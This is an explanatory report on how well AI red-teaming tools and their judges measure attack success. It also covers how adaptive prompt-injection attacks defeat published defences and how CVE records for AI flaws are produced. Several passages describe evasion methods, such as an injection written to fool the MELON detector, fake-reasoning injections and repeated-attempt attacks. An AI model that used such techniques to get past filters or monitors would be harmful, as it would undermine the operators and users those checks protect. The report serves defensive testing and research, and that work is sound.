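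Hofman and Vainshtein worked on both Fujitsu studies, and no outside group appears to have repeated either one. The closest independent check is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions. It covers safety judges, the models researchers use to label harmful output, rather than complete scanners. The team ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies.

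On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. When the harmful requests were undisguised, the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. This is direct evidence against reusing one set of error rates for every model.

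The result comes from a sample of largely difficult cases, so it doesn't mean that an evaluator is wrong about half of everything it reads. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. The sample also left out every breach that the first judge had missed, so the study can't show how common those were.

Its findings on repeated attacks are more relevant to red-teaming products. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Several of Promptfoo's strategies also keep trying until the evaluator reports a success, so they may have the same weakness. If an evaluator wrongly flags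 15% of failed attacks, and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts have an 80% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because similar replies tend to cause similar errors. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Adding more judges does not always make verdicts more accurate. In the same study, nearly all the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict. Erez and colleagues also tried a majority vote among Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, which was slightly less accurate than Grok-4.1 alone.

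### What counts as a success

Evaluators can also disagree because they apply different definitions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harmful output, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the evaluator model.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 2,080 replies, which came from running two attacks on two fairly old models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first author labelled by hand the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks, GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. By those labels, GCG succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928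 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 hand-labelled successes.

In one case, the attacker asked for fake news and Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others classed it as parody. Wan and colleagues explain that an evaluator can check whether the model did as it was told or whether the output could hurt anyone, and these two criteria give different results for the pirate story. A made-up phone number from the shop's assistant is similar, because the assistant has complied with the attacker but hasn't exposed a real customer.

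Many evaluators give a score instead of a yes or no, so the tool's developer or user has to choose the score at which an attack counts as successful. Using one evaluator with a scale of 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues measured a success rate of 4.6% for the GCG attack when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. Another evaluator's rate hardly changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were at one end of the scale or the other.

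Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a threshold of this kind in a toolkit now available to developers. Its evaluator gives 0 for a refusal, 0.3 if the agent engages with the attack or leaks something useful without committing the full violation, 0.7 for a substantial violation and 1.0 for a complete one. A partial success counts as a breach at the default threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.7. If ten attacks on the shop's assistant produced five scores of 0, three of 0.3, one of 0.7 and one of 1.0, the success rate would be 50% at the default threshold and 20% at 0.7.

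The low threshold is useful for finding near misses, such as a reply that confirms the neighbour has placed an order but withholds the address, but it makes the rate hard to compare with that of a tool that counts only complete breaches. Strands Agents also excludes attacks that ended in an error, such as an application crash, from the rate. If two of the ten attacks breach the assistant and two others crash it, the rate is two out of eight, or 25%. Developers who calculate their own totals have to be careful, because the toolkit's "passed" field is always true for an attack that ended in an error.

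### When two rates can be compared

Companies often use success rates to compare two models, or the same application before and after a fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026) that such comparisons are justified only if both rates estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

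A well-known 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but the two rates are not comparable. The new attack had 392 attempts at each harmful request and needed to succeed only once, whereas the rival had one attempt. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the difference could come from the number of attempts.

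Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the most effective had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Similarly, if the shop allowed ten attempts per request before its fix and only one afterwards, the success rate would probably fall even if the fix did nothing.

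A comparison can also be wrong because the evaluator makes different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail 50% of the time, and an evaluator that judges about 80% of the replies from each correctly. The average measured failure rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This could happen if the evaluator caught 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flagged 16% of the unsuccessful ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. A single accuracy figure for a vendor's evaluator therefore doesn't show that the vendor's comparisons are fair.

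Wan and colleagues found that two evaluators gave opposite safety rankings for the two Llama models they tested. The HarmBench classifier put GCG's success rate at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation service put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Most of the moderation service's false alarms on Llama-3 came from refusals, many of them in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons. The study used one annotator, one set of prompts and two small models, and the difference between the HarmBench classifier's two rates could be due to chance. The results are still a clear reason not to choose a model because of a few percentage points from one evaluator.

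The verdicts also depend on whether the test prompts ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published comparison of jailbreaks, and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Another prompt in the same collection, listed under adult content, asked for tips on using dating apps. A model that answers such prompts will have a high "attack success rate" without having done anything wrong.

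Red teaming can still find individual flaws, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt that use from their criticism. If the shop's assistant has given out a neighbour's real phone number once, the shop has a flaw to fix, whatever the overall rate.

### What this means for commercial products

The arithmetic applies to any product whose evaluator makes mistakes, including closed-source products, and so do the effects of changing the threshold, the definition of success or the number of attempts. The measured error rates can't be assumed to apply to products the studies didn't test. None of these studies tested Promptfoo with its default GPT-5 grader, Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, OpenAI Red Teaming or Palo Alto Networks' product. Brokman and colleagues tested PyRIT, which Microsoft's product is built on, but they used an early version from 2024.

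The studies also dealt mainly with models' answers to general harmful requests. They didn't measure how well evaluators detect that an agent has emailed the wrong customer or looked up an order it wasn't authorized to see. Evaluators might do better on such tasks, since a fixed rule can check, for example, whether a reply contains a phone number that the tester planted in the database, but they might do worse when the evidence is spread over a long conversation and a log of tool calls.

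Customers can check the evaluator's verdicts themselves if the product lets them export the full transcripts, including those of attacks that the evaluator cleared. Reviewing only the flagged attacks exposes false alarms but no missed breaches. In the shop's run of 2,000 attacks, a careful review of the 375 flagged ones would confirm 90 real breaches. The other ten would be among the 1,625 cleared attacks, and a random sample of 100 of those would have a slightly better than even chance of missing all ten.

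## Whether tests built on known attacks predict resistance to new ones

Suppose the shop's red-teaming tool sends 300 attacks to the support assistant, the evaluator judges every reply correctly, and none of the attacks works. The report covers only attacks the tool could produce. Someone outside the shop may try others and change them based on the assistant's replies.

### What a clean run rules out

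If each attack had a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attacks would all fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is close to 3/n. With Promptfoo's default of five tests per plugin, it is 45%, so the shop learns very little from five failed requests for other customers' data.

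Even a 1% attack success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is about 63%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and a tool's attempts often aren't. If the tool sent 30 requests in ten disguises each, and all ten versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the shop would have only 30 independent attempts, and the upper limit would be nearly 10%.

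The limit also applies only to attacks from the same source as the 300, meaning the same attacker model, strategies and description of the application. Sending more attacks from that source can't put a limit on the success rate of a technique that the tool doesn't use.

The same attacker can get different results from one run to the next. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The models broke into all three of its services in 25, 56, 61 and 85 of their runs, so a single run of the weakest attacker would probably have missed at least one of the ways in. However, provider outages cut short 39 runs by the model that succeeded in 61, and the target was an ordinary server with flaws such as a weak password, not an LLM application.

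### Attacks adjusted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three of the defences add to the prompt, for example by marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are separate filters that look for malicious text. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

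All the attacks followed the same loop: propose an attack, score the system's response, then modify the most promising versions. In some tests, the team trained an attacker model by rewarding it for success. In others, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario, or people wrote the attacks. The team also used an attack that calculates which changes to the text would help most.

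The table shows results for the rewriting attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which the injection arrives in a tool result. "Fixed" is a single attack template supplied with AgentDojo. Each percentage is the share of scenarios, not attempts, in which an attack worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
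|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

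The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without defenses, so its results couldn't show whether the defenses helped. Against the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard gave the model some protection, although PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%.

A list of older attacks can miss one written to evade a specific defence, such as MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. An attacker model given this information wrote an injection that told the target model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising. A library compiled before MELON existed would have had no reason to include that instruction. The success rate on a Llama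 model rose from 76% without information about MELON's method to 95% with it.

Part of the rise in the table could come from repetition, since the adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries. To separate repetition from adaptation, the OpenAI study *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from earlier replies. The sequence succeeded more often, especially with more queries, so adaptation helps the attacker beyond repetition alone.

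Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would certainly fail in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it can decide what to do. The identity check in the shop's order lookup also works outside the model. Such code can still contain mistakes, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defences against an attacker who knows their rules.

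### Later tests of the same idea

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The fixed-attack averages use the most successful attack on each defence, which is a harder test than a single template and may partly explain the smaller gap. PIGuard and MELON were again among the strongest defences on fixed tests, but adaptive attacks on that group still succeeded up to 50% of the time.

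Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long defences lasted. They hid three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and sent ten attacks per round, with each round building on the last. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, five of the defences had leaked something but none had collapsed. In longer runs, all five collapsed, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. The leaks stayed small for a long time, then jumped to nearly everything in a single round, so early results gave little idea of when a defence would fail.

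Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems. Their conclusions go further than their results. They report that no secrets leaked through a filter on the chatbot's output, but the filter and the scoring program both searched for the exact text of the secrets, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter and been counted as safe. They also write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced only minor leaks.

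The most recent test, from Google DeepMind in November 2026, used much stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set 16 attacking agents to work on each scenario. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and had up to 320 tries in total. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attackers hide text in the booking result to make the assistant record a false blood pressure reading. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

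| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

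Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attacker but failed in a third of the scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself with more tries. Still, tests with the weaker attacker ranked the models in almost the right order. A test with a modest attacker may therefore help a company choose between models even when it badly underestimates how often the chosen one will fail.

These rates don't describe finished products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defences and chose harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse than theft or deletion. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash had its normal defences and the attackers had only 25 tries per scenario. The attackers succeeded in six of the 80 scenarios, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two.

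### A public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a prompt-injection competition in late 2025 with support from government institutes and model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also kept the agent's final reply from revealing it.

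The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the scenario rates in the two tables. Participants still broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. A random sample of 300 attempts on Opus would have had about a one in five chance of containing no successes.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A strong model can therefore resist every attack in a library collected from weak models without being tested much, whereas attacks that have worked on a strong model are useful for testing almost any model.

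Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The competition can show that a model is breakable and roughly how models compare, but not how often real attacks on a particular product would succeed. Gray Swan has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

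### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with their automated rewriting attack on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because they had many independent attempts at each scenario and the automated attack had one run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the automated attack did better than the other two.

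By July 2026, automated attackers had improved. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, against a changing group of defending models that were training at the same time. On scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had. Its training had used different goals and environments, so it wasn't repeating memorised answers to those scenarios. However, OpenAI built GPT-Red for its own use, and the red-teaming products that customers can buy may not include an attacker as strong.

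*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger advantage for automation. With the same number of queries, the automated program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, 3.9 times as many as the 12 that human experts found. The comparison covers only this model and does not account for how much time or money each side spent.

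### What counts as a new attack

Wei and colleagues describe 12 of their 47 findings as novel attack patterns. Their program starts with prompts from sources such as vulnerability databases and academic papers, then changes the wording, sentence structure or context. It also has to keep its attacks sufficiently different from one another. This prevents it from reporting the same jailbreak repeatedly, but the program compares the attacks only with each other, so an attack could meet the requirement and still be well known in the field.

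GPT-Red shows how hard it is to judge whether an attack is new. Wallace and colleagues illustrate its "novel and intricate" strategies with a search result written to look like the target model's own reasoning. The model then treated the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. People in the Gray Swan competition had already used fake reasoning nearly 14,000 times, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. The technique was not new, although GPT-Red may well have found it independently and the details of its attack may be new.

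The attacks that broke the published defences also used familiar techniques. Nasr and colleagues looked through their program's attempts and noticed encodings, translations, fake system logs and other known tricks, but no completely new strategy. Knowing the techniques in advance would not have been enough to stop these attacks, because the defences failed against particular versions of those techniques.

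Kurakin and colleagues tested the value of old attacks more directly by giving attackers a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model and having them attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the attacker, the library raised the success rate within 150 tries from 9% to 27%. It made almost no difference to Argon, a stronger attacker, which succeeded 65% of the time without it and 66% with it. Argon improved much more, to 95%, when it started with an empty library but could save strategies that worked against the current target and reuse them in later scenarios.

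A direct test would involve freezing a tool's attacks on a certain date, using them to score several applications, and checking whether the scores predicted which applications fell to techniques published later. None of these studies did that. They show that a good score can disappear when the attacker improves, but the shop can't use them to estimate the probability that its assistant will resist next year's attacks.

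### Gaps in testing agents

Some attacks are hard to test because of how the tool works, even if its library of attacks is up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, worked with the OWASP AI Exchange to examine PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). The assessors connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services and compared its features with the steps in their earlier guide to testing agents.

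They found PyRIT useful for holding long adversarial conversations, scoring replies and keeping logs. But PyRIT has no built-in model of an agent's state, permissions or tool use, so any roles or memories in a test are simulated. One suggested test gives an agent a temporary promotion and checks whether it keeps the extra access afterwards. If the shop tried this, PyRIT could show that the assistant still claimed to be a manager, but not, on its own, whether the order database would give it a manager's access. The mock tools in Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent partly fill this gap.

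The assessors also found weaknesses in tracking an agent's state, simulating attacks on systems that coordinate several agents, and analysing behaviour over long tasks. For example, an attacker might email the shop on Monday with a false note about a customer's address, which the assistant stores and then uses on Thursday. A test that ends with Monday's reply would miss the harm. The research has a similar gap, since the Gray Swan competition and the November 2026 study both judged what the agent did immediately after reading the injected text.

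### Where known attacks are useful

Known attacks often keep working. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the original Gray Swan competition, but 16% of the attacks that had worked against other models also worked against it. Pressure tactics such as promising rewards or threatening punishment, which researchers had described long before the competition, were still among the most successful strategies. A company that fails a test built on known attacks has found a flaw that attackers could exploit without inventing anything new, and it can fix that flaw.

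A program can also try every strategy on every input, while a person may use only a few favourites. In the competition, the three best attack strategies against agents that use tools were mostly different from the three best against coding agents or agents that operate a screen. Someone who tested only the chat window with the latest jailbreak could easily miss the weak point.

The strongest case for these products is regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that earlier fixes still work. The Cloud Security Alliance assessors ran PyRIT through an ordinary software-testing program so that developers could repeat the same attacks whenever they retrained or updated a model. If the shop changes its model and an attack that failed last month now succeeds several times in a row, the change has probably weakened the assistant. For this purpose the attacks don't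 need to be new, and a fixed set is better than one that changes each month.

To test for new attacks, the shop could use the tool's adaptive strategies and allow them more tries. Argon still looked fairly safe after 150 tries, and Promptfoo's sample settings for Crescendo allow far fewer. Hundreds of tries for every kind of failure would be expensive, but the shop could afford them for the few most harmful kinds, such as giving out a customer's home address.

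## How a CVE record for an AI component is made and maintained

Regression tests can show whether a change has weakened the shop's assistant, but they can't show whether a library it uses has a known flaw. The shop relies on a published record to learn about such a flaw, and several organisations have to act before that record becomes an alert on the shop's screen. Suppose the assistant uses an open-source library to read documents that customers attach to their emails, and a researcher discovers that a specially prepared file makes the library run an attacker's code.

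### From report to record

The researcher would normally tell the library's maintainers in private, so that they can prepare a fixed version before attackers learn about the flaw. The maintainers or the researcher then request an identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign identifiers and publish records within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers, such as Microsoft and GitLab, that cover their own products, but researchers, bug bounty companies and national security teams can be CNAs too. A small library usually has no CNA of its own, so its maintainers might ask GitHub, which assigns identifiers for many open-source projects.

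Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, the Root must, within 72 hours of learning about the refusal, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. This may be a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, which takes cases that no other CNA covers.

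The CNA needs reasonable evidence that the flaw exists. If it still can't decide after a good-faith effort, the rules advise it to assign an identifier anyway, so people can discuss the problem under one name. It must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. The record must name an affected product and a type of vulnerability, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public source. The rules only recommend naming a fixed version, and a severity score is optional.

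As with the PyTorch flaw, the library's identifier also covers products that include the library. The supplier of a commercial chatbot that contains the library should cite that identifier in its own notice. If the supplier issues no notice, its customers may not know that the chatbot contains the library.

### GitLab's record, field by field

GitLab makes a platform where companies store code and track work. A researcher using the name joaxcar found that a prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. GitLab reserved the identifier CVE-2024-3303 in April 2024 and ten months later published the record, the CVE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025). The flaw is in the application rather than a library, but companies can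 install GitLab on their own servers, so the record has version numbers that a scanner can check.

| Field | Content | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Product | GitLab | Scanner finds the software |
| Affected versions | 16.0 to before 17.6.5; 17.7 to before 17.7.4; 17.8 to before 17.8.2 | Scanner decides whether there is a match |
| Machine-readable product name | "gitlab", with no edition | Scanner finds the software |
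| Description | Prompt injection in GitLab EE can expose a private issue | Person judges whether it matters |
| Weakness | CWE-1427 | Analyst groups similar flaws |
| Severity | 6.4 out of 10, medium | Scanner sorts alerts; person checks the reasons |
| Exploitation status | None | Person decides how urgent it is |
| Solution | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later | Person plans the repair |
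| References | An issue and a bug bounty report, both restricted | Person learns how the attack works |

A scanner needs little more than the product name and the versions, even when the flaw is prompt injection. If it finds GitLab 17.7.2 on a server, it checks the three ranges and raises an alert because 17.7.2 falls between 17.7 and 17.7.4. It would not flag 17.6.5, which is outside all three ranges.

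The record is less useful for understanding the attack. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. This fits the GitLab flaw, but neither the weakness type nor the description shows where the attacker put the text, which AI feature read it or how the private issue leaked. GitLab marked both references as requiring permission, although the CVE Program's rules recommend at least one that anybody can open. A red-teaming vendor couldn't have built a test from this record on the day it appeared.

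The US agency CISA added the exploitation status about six hours after GitLab published the record. "None" therefore means that CISA knew of no public exploit or real attack on the afternoon of 13 February 2025. The status carries that date and may be out of date for someone who reads the record a year later.

### What other databases change

Other databases then copy the record, and some add to it. The best known, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is run by the US standards agency NIST and usually has a copy within an hour. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the additions, known as enrichment. An analyst reads the references and searches the web for more, chooses a weakness type, assigns a severity score if one is missing, and lists the affected products in a standard format called CPE (Common Platform Enumeration). A second analyst checks the result.

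NIST and GitLab disagreed about how severe the flaw was. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-3303* (2025), a copy of NIST's data in a public index, includes both assessments. For a flaw of this kind, the CVSS score is the sum of one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does:

- GitLab: 1.2 + 5.2 = 6.4
- NIST: 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7

GitLab and NIST both gave the vulnerability a medium score, but they judged the attack differently. GitLab rated it as difficult and assumed that the attacker could alter data as well as read it. NIST rated it as easy and limited to reading, the only effect the public description mentions. NIST's analysts use only public material, while GitLab had the researcher's private report. GitLab may therefore have known about a further effect, or it may have overstated the harm. Outsiders can't tell which from the record.

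GitLab's description refers to GitLab EE, the Enterprise Edition, but its machine-readable product name leaves the edition open, so a scanner that used this name could raise a false alarm about the free Community Edition. NIST's other change, which matters more to a scanner, narrowed the name to the Enterprise Edition. The maintainers of Debian, a free operating system, reached the same conclusion, and Debian's *CVE-2024-3303* marks their GitLab package as not affected.

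Enrichment also removed the specific weakness type. NIST's *CVE-2024-3303 Detail* (2025) lists the weakness as "Insufficient Information" instead of CWE-1427, so a search of NIST's data for prompt-injection flaws by weakness type would miss this one. NIST's analysts choose from a shortened list of weakness types, which may or may not explain their choice here.

OSV generates its entry automatically from the CVE list, keeping GitLab's weakness type and score, and ties the version ranges to GitLab's code repository. OSV's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) has all three ranges, but its separate list of affected versions contains three releases, none older than 17.7. A tool that checked only the list of versions would report a server running 16.5 as unaffected, even though that version falls within the vulnerable ranges.

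### The match in the customer's scanner

The shop can get alerts about its document library more easily than about GitLab, because the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV list the library by registry and package name, as they do PyTorch. The shop's scanner can look up the library every time a developer changes the code.

Commercial scanners often use their vendor's own database, which adds another step. In *Gitlab Gitlab* (2025), the scanner vendor Rapid7 says it added its entry for the GitLab flaw on 22 April 2025, 68 days after GitLab published the record. A company that relied on this entry alone would not have learned about the flaw until then, even though GitLab had released the fix and supplied every field a scanner needs.

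Mistakes in the version fields cause wrong results that look normal. Another record listed under CWE-1427 covers Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder, a Salesforce programming tool. The record's description and version field cover everything before 1.12.1, but its second block of machine-readable data stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that uses the second block would report versions from 1.11.6 up to 1.12.1 as unaffected, although Salesforce lists them as vulnerable. Salesforce updated the record a week after publishing it, but the mismatch remained.

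In another record, for the AI coding tool Windsurf, the security company Tenable lists only version 1.10.7 as affected and names no fixed version. Tenable isn't Windsurf's supplier and may have tested only that release. A scanner can't determine from this record whether 1.10.6 or 1.10.8 is safe.

Once the alert about the document library arrives, someone at the shop has to decide how urgent it is. As with the PyTorch flaw, the urgency depends on where the files come from. The assistant opens files from strangers, so an attacker can reach the flaw by sending the shop a file.

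### Corrections and disputes

The CNA that published a record is responsible for correcting it. GitLab could add the edition to its product name, and Salesforce could fix its version numbers, but anyone else has to ask them to. NIST can change only its own additions. In an emergency, a top-level Root can ask the CVE Program's secretariat to correct a record when the CNA hasn't, and a Root can transfer a record to another CNA that should have handled it.

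Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should correct material errors and update a record after an important change, such as the release of a fix. A CNA may also weigh the effort of an update against its value, so an old record for a little-used AI library may stay incomplete permanently.

Anybody may dispute a record. Suppose the maintainers of the document library argue that it was never meant to open files from strangers and that its manual warns against doing so. Under the rules, the CNA should first try to settle the matter with them. If that fails, the maintainers can start a formal dispute under a separate procedure. If the CNA decides there was no vulnerability, it can reject the record but must explain why. It can also merge two records for the same flaw, or split one record that covers several.

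If the two sides still disagree, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Members of the CVE Program that display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. The shop might get an alert about a flaw that the maintainers say doesn't exist. The tag doesn't settle who is right, so the shop would have to read the explanation and check how its own assistant uses the library.

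### NIST enriches fewer records

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It attributed the change to growth in submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. A backlog had been building up since early 2024.

NIST now gives priority to flaws in three classes:

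- those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software", as a presidential order defines it

All other records still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so a second score like the one on the GitLab flaw will be less common. It moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category and may return to them as resources allow. Users can ask for a particular record by email.

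This policy doesn't exclude AI software, but few AI libraries clearly qualify as critical. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the categories of critical software, which include operating systems, web browsers, network controls and backup software, but not AI frameworks or model servers. A library counts only when it is built into a product from one of these categories and the product can't run without it. The order's wording is broader, covering software with direct access to computing or network resources, which could describe many model servers.

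More AI libraries may qualify through federal use than as critical software. US agencies use plenty of AI software, so a flaw in a library as common as PyTorch could well qualify. A flaw in the shop's document library probably wouldn't, unless an agency used the library and NIST knew about it.

For a library outside the three classes, the effect depends on the customer's scanner. One expert quoted by Security Magazine expects a significant effect on tools that rely on NIST's product names, since an unenriched record may not have any. Scanners that look up packages in OSV or the GitHub Advisory Database don't need those names. The effect is therefore likely to be greatest for AI software installed outside the package registries, such as desktop assistants.

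Other organisations fill part of the gap. When Salesforce published records for its AI programming tools without severity scores, CISA added the scores. CNAs can also supply the product names. GitLab did so but left out an edition, which shows why a second check was useful. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

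### Record numbers in 2026

The number of new CVE records grew faster in 2026 than forecasters had expected. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, predicted 50,000 for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in April Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, predicted 70,135, up from 48,171 in 2025. By 18 September there were already more than 67,000. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cites a projection of about 96,000 by the end of December, about twice the 2025 total.

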